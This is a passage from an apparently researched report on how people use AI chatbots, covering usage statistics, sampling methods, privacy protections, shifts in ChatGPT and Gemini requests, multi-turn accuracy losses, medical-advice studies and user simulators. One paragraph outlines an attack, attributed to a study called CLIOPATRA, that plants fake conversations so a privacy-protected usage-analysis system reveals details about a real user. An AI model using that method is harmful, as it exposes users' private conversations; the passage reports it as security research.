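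A developer who wants to know each subject's share of requests needs the narrow count, 10.2% for health, because wide counts for every subject would overlap and add up to far more than 100%. A developer who wants to know how often the assistant could harm someone's health needs the wide count. If 4% of answers touching on health contained a serious mistake, the estimated share of all conversations with such a mistake would be 0.4% using the narrow count and 0.9% using the wide one.

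OpenAI uses yet another definition of health. Its health label includes fitness, beauty and self-care, so a question about eyebrows counts. But OpenAI classifies a user "feeling worried" under relationships and personal reflection, and a question about recent breakthroughs in cancer research under specific information. In a separate report, summarised in Becker's *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare*, OpenAI says that more than 5% of ChatGPT messages worldwide relate to healthcare. That is half the lower Rutgers figure, but it counts messages rather than conversations and covers the whole world.

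According to the same OpenAI report, one in four regular users sends a message about healthcare each week. In the Rutgers panel, 49% had at least one conversation during the year with health as a main or secondary subject. A subject can make up a small share of traffic even when half the users bring it up.

### Messages, conversations and tokens

In a hypothetical log of ten conversations, nine people each send two messages about a recipe, and a tenth sends 42 while fixing a computer program. Programming is 10% of the conversations but 70% of the messages (42 of 60).

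OpenAI has sampled messages in two ways. For its original study, Chatterji and colleagues sampled conversations and drew one message at random from each, so a long conversation counted no more than a short one. The later monthly data gives every message an equal chance of selection, so long conversations count for more. OpenAI says the reported shares differ somewhat as a result. Anyone comparing the study with the monthly data may mistake the change in sampling for a change in user behaviour.

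Counting by tokens, the word fragments that models process, raises programming's share further. If each programming message includes 500 words of code and each recipe message has ten words, programming makes up over 99% of the text. *State of AI* (2026) counts this way for OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, and finds that programming and technology exceed 80% of Claude's use there. In Tamkin and colleagues' analysis, coding made up 15–25% of conversations on Claude's own site and in the two big public collections. OpenRouter also has different users, so the counting method explains only part of the gap. Tokens are the right unit for someone buying computers, but a poor measure of how many people want help with code.

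Researchers who use two classifiers must also decide how to count the turns on which the classifiers disagree. Zhao and colleagues ran a second toxicity filter on WildChat. At least one filter flagged 10.46% of user turns, but both flagged only 3.73%. When the researchers examined the turns that only one filter had flagged, most were toxic, so requiring agreement would have missed more than half of the toxic turns. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) requires agreement, counting a turn as political only if two models classify it that way. This makes sense for studying the politics of those turns, where false positives would distort the results, but it will tend to underestimate how common they are.

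All of these methods analyze each conversation separately. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of Claude's traffic, acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell whether users acted on the advice they got. The methods also can't show when one person asks an innocent question every day for a month, each leading to the next.

### Privacy, and whether anyone can check

WildChat's users consented to publication, and Zhao and colleagues used software to remove names, phone numbers and similar details in ten languages. They also replaced internet addresses with scrambled codes, but the same address always gets the same code. They acknowledge that researchers could combine these codes with browser details to link one person's conversations. This helps researchers study habits, but it is also a risk to anyone who revealed a little about themselves in each conversation.

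OpenAI publishes only totals, and adds random noise to them under a scheme called differential privacy. The scheme limits how much any single message can affect what OpenAI publishes:

P(result with the message) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

OpenAI sets ε to 2, so a single message can make a published result at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from an allowance, δ, equal to one divided by the number of messages sent in the period. In the technical document, this guarantee applies only to a single message, although the methodology page describes it as protecting an individual or even a small group. Someone who sends hundreds of messages a month therefore gets a weaker guarantee. However, OpenAI samples only 100,000 of many billions of messages each month, so few people will have more than one in the sample.

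Clio has no mathematical guarantee of privacy, because its output is written descriptions rather than numbers, so Anthropic relies on a series of imperfect checks. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes an attack on these checks that adds fake conversations to Claude's traffic. For instance, enough fake conversations could push a group containing one real person's conversation past the minimum size, and the group's description could then reveal something about that person. In August 2026 Anthropic presented a pilot that lets outside researchers run studies with Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, and published descriptions from it. Anthropic reported that hired testers had failed to identify any user. *CLIOPATRA* replies that the audit did not consider an attacker who can both plant conversations and read the results, which the pilot makes more likely. The attack might need millions of fake conversations,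 so a casual attacker is unlikely to manage it. But the protection then depends on the cost of planting them, and *CLIOPATRA* cites a claim that malicious actors already do this routinely.

Protecting users' privacy also makes the companies' figures hard to check. As Anka Reuel, a Stanford computer scientist, told Guo in *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, "There is no independent source to corroborate it." *AI Fiction in the Wild* points out that recent reports from OpenAI and Anthropic never mention erotic content. In WildChat, sexual material accounts for 88.5% of the user turns that OpenAI's own filter flagged. The omission need not be deliberate, because none of OpenAI's 24 labels is for sexual content, so an erotic story is counted as fiction, under "writing". But OpenAI chose the labels, and outsiders can't apply different ones to the same messages.

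Reuel and colleagues built the AI Observatory as an independent source. It combines 24,521 conversations from seven existing collections, in which about 5,000 users talked to 52 models between 2023 and 2025. These are enough to show differences between models that a single company's report would miss. But the sample is still small, and it leaves out people who would have refused to take part in any of the seven collections. *Who's in Charge?* publishes its classifier's instructions so that others can compare assistants. If OpenAI or Google ran them on its own traffic, the counts would at least use the same definition.

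## What people ask for, compared with what was planned and tested

Before ChatGPT, developers used OpenAI's GPT-3 through an API, an interface that let their programs send text to the model and get an answer back. They could also type to the model themselves on an OpenAI web page called the Playground. Their requests give an early picture of what people wanted from a model that would attempt almost anything. OpenAI also used these requests to check how well the public datasets of the time prepared a model for real customers.

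### GPT-3's first customers

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used Playground requests to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that does what the user asks instead of continuing the user's text. OpenAI first had to ask contractors to make up requests, because customers seldom gave the original GPT-3 plain instructions. A customer who wanted a story about a frog, for example, might type its opening lines and let the model continue. Some of the contractors' requests were for any task they could think of, and some came with worked examples. Others were based on the planned uses that customers had described when they applied to join the API's waiting list.

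Once an early InstructGPT was in the Playground, customers began giving it real instructions. Contractors sorted these by use:

| Use | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| Generation (writing something new) | 45.6% |
| Open question answering (from general knowledge) | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarising | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Other | 3.5% |
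| Closed question answering (from a text the user supplies) | 2.6% |
| Extracting details from a text | 1.9% |

Public datasets concentrated on classification (sorting text into given categories, such as spam and not spam) and question answering, which are easy to mark. Classification and the two kinds of question answering made up about 18% of requests, while generation and brainstorming made up about 57%.

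To find out whether this mattered, the researchers trained copies of GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two large public collections of language tasks with written instructions. They trained a baseline copy on only about 13,000 requests, mostly typed by customers or made up by contractors, with answers written by contractors. Contractors then compared the models' answers to requests from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the T0 model's answer to the baseline's 26.8% of the time, the FLAN model's 29.8% of the time, and InstructGPT's 73.4% of the time.

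InstructGPT's score partly reflects extra training on contractors' rankings of several answers to the same request. The fairer comparison is between the baseline and the two models trained on public tasks, since all three learned by imitating example answers. The baseline won at least 70% of the time, with about a seventy-fifth as many examples. Training on public tasks still helped, since both models did better than plain GPT-3, but they only matched GPT-3 given a carefully written prompt.

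Part of the baseline's advantage may have come from style, because the contractors who judged the answers belonged to the team that had written the baseline's examples and may have preferred answers that resembled their own. This is less likely given that a second group, who had written none of the training data, ranked OpenAI's own models in much the same way. The researchers also attribute the advantage to the public datasets, which focus on easily marked tasks and lack the variety of real users' requests.

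The table probably understates repetitive business use. It leaves out finished products built on the API, and OpenAI removed requests that shared a long identical opening and kept at most 200 from any one customer. A company that sent the same classification instruction with a million different product reviews would hardly appear. The table is therefore a better guide to the variety of things people tried than to how often they used GPT-3 for each.

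InstructGPT could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, even though more than 96% of its training requests were in English and very few involved code. OpenAI could tell from the mix of requests where it had little evidence, but not whether the model would handle these rare kinds of request well.

### Tasks that researchers had overlooked

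A year later, in *The Shifted and The Overlooked*, Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared 2,911 public English text datasets from Hugging Face with 94,145 samples from ShareGPT of conversations from ChatGPT's early months. (Siru Ouyang led this study, and Long Ouyang led the one on InstructGPT.)

GPT-4 labelled the ShareGPT samples. For each request, it named the subject, wrote a one-sentence summary, and then named the task in its own words. The researchers showed it a few earlier examples each time so that it wouldn't invent a new name for every task, but it still produced 13,783 different names. They used software to merge names that meant the same thing, such as "cooking tips" and "recipe suggestions", and then checked the results by hand. Three graduate students reviewed 100 of GPT-4's labels and found none entirely wrong.

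Question answering and text classification made up more than two-thirds of the public datasets, while almost every request in ShareGPT was for free-form text or output in a format the user specified. The sources also differed, with more than 80% of the datasets drawing their text from Wikipedia and news.

Siru Ouyang and colleagues identified six kinds of task that researchers had neglected or studied in a very different form. Analysis made up 7.3% of the samples, evaluation 4%, discussion 3.8%, advice 3%, planning 2.7% and design 2.5%, or about 23% in total. Researchers had worked on planning since the 1960s, for example, but even recent tests tended to involve simple actions such as stacking blocks. One ShareGPT user, by contrast, wanted a route from London to Nice and back to Calais, with fixed dates, a daughter in the car, no more than five hours' driving a day and stops to charge an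 electric vehicle.

Computer programs had given advice since the 1970s, but usually within one profession and in answer to questions with a rigid form. By contrast, someone in ShareGPT described a father who called them names and threatened to throw them out, and asked whether to be concerned. Coding was the exception, since many requests resembled the existing tests of writing and fixing code. But users also asked for help simplifying or organising a program, which the tests seldom covered.

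The size of the mismatch is less certain than its direction. The researchers identified the datasets' tasks from the datasets' own descriptions, but used GPT-4 to label the conversations. The request about the father could count as either "question answering", which describes the form of an exchange, or "advice", which describes its purpose. The comparison also gives an obscure dataset the same weight as a widely used one. ShareGPT may over-represent impressive designs and clever plans because people chose which conversations to publish.

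Still, both studies found the same gap with different users and different methods. Neither shows that anyone expected people to ask mainly for classification. Academic researchers built most of these datasets to measure progress on problems they could score, not to predict what the public would type into a chatbot.

### ChatGPT from 2024 to 2026

Later data show how quickly even an accurate picture of requests goes out of date. In October 2026 OpenAI released version 3.0 of Signals, its public data on the use of ChatGPT. It covers a million messages a month from July 2024 to September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through all 24 files:

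| | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Technical help | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| All other topics | 24.3% | 37.1% |
| Related to work, on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

Practical guidance covers how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, health and fitness. Technical help means programming, mathematics and data analysis. The "all other" row covers everything outside the four named topics, including looking up facts, products and recipes, as well as chat, role-play and conversations about relationships.

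A type of request can become more common even as its share of all messages falls. According to The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT*, people sent ChatGPT 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2.6 billion a day a year later, while the share unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73%. Work messages therefore increased from about 212 million a day to about 700 million. With 2.6 billion messages a day, a type of request that makes up one in a million messages occurs about 2,600 times a day.

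### Why the mix changed

Much of the move away from work came from existing users. The 2025 study by Chatterji and colleagues, which the Signals data continue, grouped users by when they signed up. More than two-thirds of the growth in non-work use came from changes within those groups, and the rest came from new groups. In OpenAI's *How People Really Use ChatGPT* (2025), a recorded discussion of the study, David Deming says the earliest users started with coding and writing for their jobs and gradually found other uses.

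But a group's requests can also change because some of its members leave. Suppose 100 people sign up in the same month, 40 of them programmers, and 20 of the programmers later move to a specialised coding tool. The group will send ChatGPT fewer requests about work, even though the remaining 80 people ask for the same things as before. The study's result rules out new sign-ups as the main cause, but it doesn't show whether people changed their habits or left.

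OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task, out of 53 that a classifier could recognise. The task count is a running total, so, like Zhu and colleagues' count, it can only rise. The sample covers accounts opened from mid-October 2025, with activity until the end of May 2026, so the six-month results must come from people who joined in the first few weeks.

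The users also changed. Rijo reports that people with typically feminine first names sent 42.2% of messages in July 2024 and 51.8% in September 2026. The share of messages from adults under 25 fell from 39.3% to 30.6%, while the share from people aged 65 and over tripled to 2.7%.

The change in names can explain at most about half of the fall in the work share. The feminine-name group grew by 9.6 percentage points, so even if everyone with a masculine name had asked only about work and nobody with a feminine name ever had, the work share would have fallen by only 9.6 points. If the two groups differed by a more believable 20 points, the change in names would explain less than two points of the fall. It should also have raised the writing share rather than lowered it, since Deming says that women use ChatGPT for writing more than men do.

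Growth in the number of users in Africa and Asia doesn't explain the main trends either. Rijo found the same changes within most of the roughly 150 countries in the data. If new countries joining had caused the changes, they would appear in the world total but not within each country.

New features clearly matter for images, because people ask for more pictures when a product can make good ones. Since the shares must add up to 100%, growth in media also pushes every other topic down. To remove this effect, one can leave media out and recalculate:

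writing in July 2024: 34.1 / 98.0 = 34.8%

writing in September 2026: 21.4 / 91.2 = 23.5%

Writing still falls by more than 11 points, compared with nearly 13 in the published figures. Pictures displaced only a little of it.

Coding has probably moved to other products, including Codex, which OpenAI leaves out of these data. Nobody outside the companies can say how many requests moved. Technical help would have kept its 13.5% share in September 2026 if people had sent about ten more technical messages for every 100 messages of any kind that they actually sent. If all ten had been for work, the work share would have been about 39%, which is higher than the actual 32.2% but still far below the 51.6% of July 2024.

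The coders missing from the data can't explain the decline in writing, because adding their messages would make writing an even smaller share of the total. Most of the fall in technical help had also happened by mid-2025, when Chatterji and colleagues put its share at about 5%.

That leaves the drop in writing only partly explained. People may have found other things to do with ChatGPT, as Deming suggests, and some writing may have moved into email programs and word processors with AI built in. OpenAI's data can't distinguish between these two explanations.

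### How the product affects the requests

Google's figures look quite different. In *Google’s AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) analysed 14.7 million interactions from 6 to 19 April 2026 across the Gemini app, AI Mode (which answers questions inside Google Search) and unpaid use of Gemini's API. In the app and AI Mode, only 13.5% of conversations were about work. Leisure made up 26.4%, education 20.7%, household activities 11% and personal care 9%.

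Work's share of use in Google's data was less than half the share OpenAI reports for ChatGPT. One likely reason is that AI Mode, which had over a billion monthly users, is part of a search engine, and people may open a search engine more often to settle a question about a film than to draft a report. This is a guess, because Google publishes the two products' shares together. The companies also used different classifiers, and neither included ordinary business customers.

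Google made a similar choice about its own API, and that choice affects its findings about what people ask Gemini. Iscenko and colleagues left the API out when they studied life at home, because developers use it for separate pieces of skilled work. They included it when they studied jobs, because they would otherwise have missed much of the coding.

The researchers also compared requests with the American Time Use Survey, in which people record everything they do for 24 hours. A sensible designer might plan from similar data, expecting questions about each activity in proportion to the time people spend on it. That plan would be about half right for broad activities in the United States, excluding work and sleep. Activities that took more time tended to have a larger share of conversations, and time spent accounted for nearly 50% of the variation in that share. For the most detailed activities,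 the figure was about 20%.

Dealing with the government made up nearly twenty times as large a share of AI conversations as of the time people recorded in diaries. Professional and personal services were over seven times as common as the diaries would suggest, education 5.8 times and shopping nearly three times. Eating and drinking were only about one-eighteenth as common. The largest errors are easy to understand in hindsight, because a single form can raise a dozen questions, while people can spend an hour over dinner without needing to ask anything.

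Comparisons with Claude are less direct. Iscenko and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 figures, in which Claude users handed over a whole task in 45% of conversations and worked on it with Claude in 52%. Gemini users asked for a whole task in under 10% of conversations about analytical or creative work, and in more than a quarter of those about routine office work such as bookkeeping. Google's five categories included one for a first draft that the user would still need to finish, which Anthropic might have counted as handing the task over. The gap probably comes partly from these definitions and partly from Claude's greater use for coding.

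In the 2024 logs described earlier, programming made up a much smaller share of conversations on Microsoft's Copilot than on Claude's own site. Both products have changed in the two years since, but the figures show that two companies with similar technology could need quite different tests.

Customers also ask assistants for help with work outside their own jobs. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) analysed more than 800,000 messages from American ChatGPT users. It estimates that 16.8% of work messages concerned tasks associated with another occupation. Among messages about tasks that belong to a particular occupation, the figure was 43.5%. A company that builds an assistant for salespeople might plan for pitches and follow-up emails, then find that they also ask it to analyse customer data or check a contract.

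The device must affect requests too, but OpenAI's files don't separate phones from computers. There is a hint of this effect in Google's results, where car mechanics were more than twice as likely as other workers to use images or video in their conversations, and asked about testing parts and rewiring vehicles. A worn brake part is much easier to photograph with a phone than with a desktop computer, so tests that use only typed descriptions would miss some of what mechanics send.

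### School terms, tax returns and the time of day

Requests also change with the time of year and current events. In Rutgers University's panel of American ChatGPT users, questions about schoolwork rose in late August, dipped at Thanksgiving, fell by half over the winter break and declined again in summer. Sports questions followed big games, and political questions followed the news.

The school year complicates the comparison between July 2024 and September 2026, because schools in much of the world are closed in July and open in September. Practical guidance includes tutoring, so its rise from 26.1% to 28.1% could be entirely due to the school term. Comparing September with September would be safer. The much larger falls in writing and technical help probably aren't seasonal, because September should bring more essays and mathematics homework than July.

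Google's sample, taken over two weeks in April, has a similar problem. It included 15 April, the usual deadline for American tax returns, and Iscenko and colleagues warn that tax questions may have made some occupations, such as accountants, look more prominent than usual. Tax questions may also have inflated the twentyfold figure for government services. Government questions would still be unusually common unless tax forms explained a great deal of that figure, but a sample from October might give a noticeably smaller one.

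Requests also change over the day. In the Rutgers panel, the share of conversations about work peaked in mid-morning, at about one in nine. The share about health peaked around 5 and 6 am, at about one in eight, compared with one in ten over the whole year. People awake at that hour may be ill, caring for a baby or simply older than the average user, so the pattern need not mean that individuals change what they ask about during the day. Google found that nearly half of conversations about medical, legal, financial and government matters took place outside nine-to-five office hours.

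It can also be hard to tell what people want to know from the subject alone. About 7.8% of the Rutgers conversations involved politics, government or law. Of these, 53% concerned the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation, and 43% were about society at large. Testing an assistant for political bias with questions about abortion and immigration policy is important, but it would miss the larger group asking about their own situation, who may lose money if an answer about their benefits is wrong.

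### What the makers say they expected

Few of the makers have said what they expected, and those who have are mostly economists who study usage and didn't design the models. So the differences above don't show that the designers were surprised. Some of what surprised this smaller group is the opposite of what you would expect from the numbers.

In OpenAI's 2025 study, work-related messages had fallen to about 30% of the total. Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, said in the recorded discussion that this share was higher than expected. Chatterji was thinking of ChatGPT as a consumer product, and assumed that business accounts and the API would look very different.

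Chatterji was also pleasantly surprised that in most writing requests, users supplied a text and asked for edits or criticism, because parents and teachers worry that children will have ChatGPT write their essays. Chatterji said the users had "presumably" written these texts themselves, but OpenAI's labels don't show whether they had. A student could paste in an essay from another chatbot and ask ChatGPT to make it sound more natural.

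Deming, who worked on the study from Harvard, had heard a lot about AI writing all of a company's code or acting as a therapist, and was surprised to find that most use was "practical and mundane in a good way". Deming also hadn't expected teachers, salespeople and engineers to use ChatGPT in such similar ways at work. Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that it was no surprise that young people used it more, but it was surprising how much more. These are the expectations of an economist outside OpenAI, and Deming thought that OpenAI's own staff had known how fast use would grow.

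According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT usage and adoption patterns at work*, ChatGPT "mostly targeted a small group of AI researchers and enthusiasts" when it launched in November 2022. Within months it had 100 million weekly users. This is good evidence that OpenAI misjudged the audience, though the company wrote the report almost three years later. It is weaker evidence about requests. AI researchers would presumably have asked fewer everyday questions, such as ones about recipes, but the report doesn't say what OpenAI expected its early users to ask.

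Google's economists had expected AI to be more useful in office jobs, and they found financial analysts and software developers heavily over-represented among American users. But they describe their results on language and images as surprising. The mix of languages was almost the same at work as elsewhere, so people were not switching to English for complex professional tasks, and only about a third of conversations were in English. Users outside the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, also generated images and videos for work about twice as often as users inside it. A company that tested professional tasks mainly in English and as text would have been poorly prepared for work in other languages and for image and video generation.

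## How requests are worded and how conversations unfold

A request for a familiar task can be off-distribution just because of its wording, as with the library visitor's question about the lighthouse book. For example, a benchmark question about paint might read: "A bedroom measures 4 m by 3.5 m and has walls 2.4 m high. One litre of paint covers 12 m². Ignoring doors and windows, how many 2.5-litre tins do two coats take?" The walls have an area of 36 m², so two coats take six litres and the answer is three tins.

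Someone decorating might start with "how much paint for a bedroom". After a general answer they add "its about 4 by 3 and a half", then "oh its dark blue now so prob 2 coats", and finally "so 2 tins?" They never mention the wall height or the tin size. Two 5-litre tins would be plenty, but two 2.5-litre tins would not be enough. The assistant has to notice what is missing and either ask or state its assumptions.

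### What people type after the first message

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort user messages from WildChat, a collection of logs from a free chatbot site. First requests made up 27% of messages, new requests 40%, retries with feedback 27%, retries without feedback 5% and praise 1%. These categories are broad. A retry with feedback may be a complaint or just add a detail, so it doesn't always mean that the previous answer was bad. A new request may be a thorough rewording of the old one.

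If 27% of messages are first requests, the average conversation has 3.7 user messages. WildChat's average is about 2.5, so the count behind that percentage seems to leave out single-message conversations. Retries would then make up a smaller share of WildChat as a whole.

After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were retries with feedback. Such retries averaged 272 characters, compared with 725 for first requests. A typical late message, such as "shorter, and lose the bit about his job", is therefore short and makes sense only with the rest of the conversation.

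People also repeat themselves. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) took conversations from a larger version of WildChat and split what each user wanted into separate pieces of information. A third of user messages only repeated something the user had already said. In conversations of up to six turns, the first message contained 56% of the information on average. The researchers used only conversations with several turns and gave simple and complicated tasks equal weight, so these figures describe longer exchanges rather than typical ones. They also don't show why people repeated themselves, though some may have been insisting on a point the assistant had ignored.

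Conversations are longer still with agents, models that carry out tasks using tools such as a file system or a web browser. Lv, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaForge*, analysed 16,000 agent sessions and found that 76% had more than one user message. Those sessions had a median of 10 user messages and a mean of about 26, so a few must have been very long. Yet the training data for the researchers' own deployed assistant contained only single-turn examples.

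Users explicitly corrected the agent in 39% of the multi-turn sessions. More than a third of the corrections came after the agent had used a tool. By far the most common complaint was that the agent had lost track of earlier context. The researchers found corrections by searching for particular words, which will miss some corrections and wrongly count some other messages. Half of the sessions came from internal company logs that outsiders can't check, and a quarter from a public collection about coding, so the median of 10 may not hold for other agents.

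### When the same facts arrive in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested whether models do worse when they receive the same facts bit by bit. They split each of 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. One was a school maths problem about Jay, who can make 20 snowballs an hour, loses two to melting every 15 minutes, and wants 60. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and later messages give the numbers.

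The researchers tested assistants with a user simulator, a language model that plays the user in place of a person. The simulator, GPT-4o-mini, revealed at most one piece per message, choosing the one that fitted best at that point and rewording it. The conversation ended when the assistant gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out, so an assistant could have several attempts.

The team ran more than 200,000 of these conversations with 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The six tasks were writing Python functions, querying databases, calling software tools, solving maths problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. Every model did worse on every task when the instructions came in pieces, and scores fell by 39% on average. GPT-4.1's score dropped from 97% to 73% on Python functions and from 93% to 46% on database queries.

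Rewording explains little of this. When the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list, models kept 95% of their original performance. To see what had changed, they ran each instruction ten times and calculated two measures:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. The models could often still do the task, but whether they succeeded depended much more on chance. The problem persisted even at a temperature of zero, the setting that minimizes randomness in a model's output.

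Laban and colleagues trace the failures mainly to models answering too early. A model guesses the missing details, gives a full solution, and then builds on that solution even when later messages contradict it. In the paint example, it might assume 2.5-litre tins and keep its total after the user mentions larger ones. The two reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying, did no better. Their replies were a third longer, which gave them more opportunity to make assumptions.

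When the simulated user restated all the facts in a final message, GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks rose from 59% to 77%, still well below the 93% it reached with the original instructions. A real user might not know when to do this, because people don't know in advance which turn of a conversation will be the last.

The simulation is harder than ordinary use in one respect, since real users in Gul and colleagues' data gave more than half of the information at once. But in a smaller test with 31 instructions, splitting each one into just two pieces made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini unreliable. In other respects the simulation is easier, because the user eventually supplies every fact and never changes the subject. Laban and colleagues therefore expect losses in real use to be larger. That isn't certain, because their simulated user only supplied facts, whereas real users often point out mistakes.

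### Newer models, and users who change their minds

Laban's team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onwards. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the drop in accuracy had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10–20% on Python.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, adapted 414 of Laban's tasks in code, databases, tools and maths. Eight models averaged 92% when they received a task in one message and 55% when it came in pieces. That average includes some small, old models, but recent ones had the same trouble outside coding:

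| | Code, whole | Code, in pieces | Maths, whole | Maths, in pieces | Tools, whole | Tools, in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% | 93% | 95% | 77% | 87% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99% | 99% | 97% | 73% | 98% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% | 88% | 95% | 65% | 95% | 51% |

Oddly, five of the eight models, from four different developers, scored either 42% or 43% on the database tasks when instructions came in pieces. Something in the tasks or the scoring may have capped the scores, in which case the overall drop exaggerates the models' weakness. The code results are more informative. The problem nearly disappeared there, which shows that models can handle instructions in pieces. Chen and colleagues suggest that recent work on coding assistants may be responsible.

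Their main experiment was about users who change their minds. Suppose someone asks for the price of four bags, considers buying two instead, and then decides to stay with four. The task is unchanged, but mentioning and rejecting a change lowered average accuracy by another 8 points. A change that the user accepted lowered it by 6, and even two clarifying questions that changed nothing lowered it by 4. The wrong answers often included the rejected or outdated detail.

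Gemini 3.7 Flash also fell from 99% to 44% on code when the user accepted a change to the function's name. An otherwise correct program would have failed if it kept the old name. That mistake is small, but it would break any other code that called the function by its new name.

Training can reduce the problem. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method that closed 75–100% of the gap on the maths task. Chen and colleagues trained four models to answer a meandering conversation as they would answer one clear statement of the final request. This raised average accuracy by 11 points. Both results come from the same kind of artificial conversation that exposed the weakness, so they don't show how much real users would gain.

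### Medical advice, with and without people

In these experiments, the user's messages always contained the necessary facts, but people with a medical problem may not know which facts are necessary. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, with conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right course of action for each. The five options ranged from looking after yourself at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK read one or two scenarios each and answered as though they were ill at home. The researchers randomly assigned them to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would. Most people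 in the last group used a search engine or went to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

| At least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names one | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
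| Participant lists one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

People who used their normal methods had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those who used the models. The models alone were right about the course of action 56.3% of the time on average. Participants who used the models were right less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as those who didn't.

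In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out necessary facts. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow answers. One user seems to have held back a symptom on purpose to check the model's suggestions against it.

The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

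More information was lost between the models' replies and the participants' answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but participants listed one in at most half as many. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed 1.33, of which 39% were correct, so they did little better than picking from the suggestions at random. The models had often suggested a correct condition without making clear which one it was.

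The scoring may exaggerate the gap between models and people. A single match counted as success, so a model that listed many conditions had more chances than a participant who listed one. The scenarios were also imaginary. Someone with a real headache knows how bad it is and has more reason to keep asking, but may be too frightened or ill to describe it well. Neither problem explains why people with a model did worse than people without one, since both groups read the same scenarios and were scored the same way.

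Scores on medical licensing exam questions did not predict this. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions where the people using them scored below 20%.

All three models are now old. Newer ones know more medicine but still depend on what the patient tells them. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on the same tasks with different simulated users. In the health cases, every model covered more of the questions a doctor should ask when the simulated patient was well informed and forthcoming than when the patient was private, hurried and new to the subject. The average gap was 7 points out of 100. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 90 with the informed patient, who volunteered blood test and scan results, and 55 with the other.

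GPT-6 Sol met 98.5% of the needs that simulated patients expressed, such as a wish for plain language, but covered only 41% of the questions it should have asked. An assistant can therefore meet nearly all the needs a patient expresses and still miss what the patient didn't think to mention.

In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions and follow-ups, GPT-5's average score also fell after the first question, from 75 to 59 out of 100. The follow-up questions may be harder, so the length of the conversation may not be the cause. Neither of these newer studies measured what people did with the advice, where Bean and colleagues found the largest loss.

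### How closely simulated users resemble people

The simplest way to make a user simulator is to give an ordinary assistant model a goal, some private facts and an instruction to behave like a user. It writes a message, reads the reply, and continues until it meets the goal. Researchers can also train a model on the users' half of real conversation logs, so that it learns to write requests instead of answers.

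Ordinary assistants make unusually pleasant users. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, had 146 people and a set of simulated users plan trips, meals, gifts and ways of learning a skill:

| | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| User messages per conversation | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Tokens per user message | 37 | 178 |
| Polite in tone | 5% | 99.8% |
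| Only positive feedback | 25% | 99.6% |
| Promised to follow the advice | 14% | 96% |

The simulated users were more likely to ask for a complete plan at the start, whereas people tended to build one up step by step. In both groups, most users began with a broad outline and then went into detail. People talked to models from several companies and the simulated users only to OpenAI's, but that can hardly explain a 95-point difference in politeness.

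Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, compared about 1,000 real conversations with simulated ones on the same tasks. They measured eight features, including length, mistakes, emotion and what users revealed about themselves. For features that fall into categories, such as the type of feedback, they calculated how far apart the two sets were:

difference = ½ × Σ |share among real users − share among simulated users|

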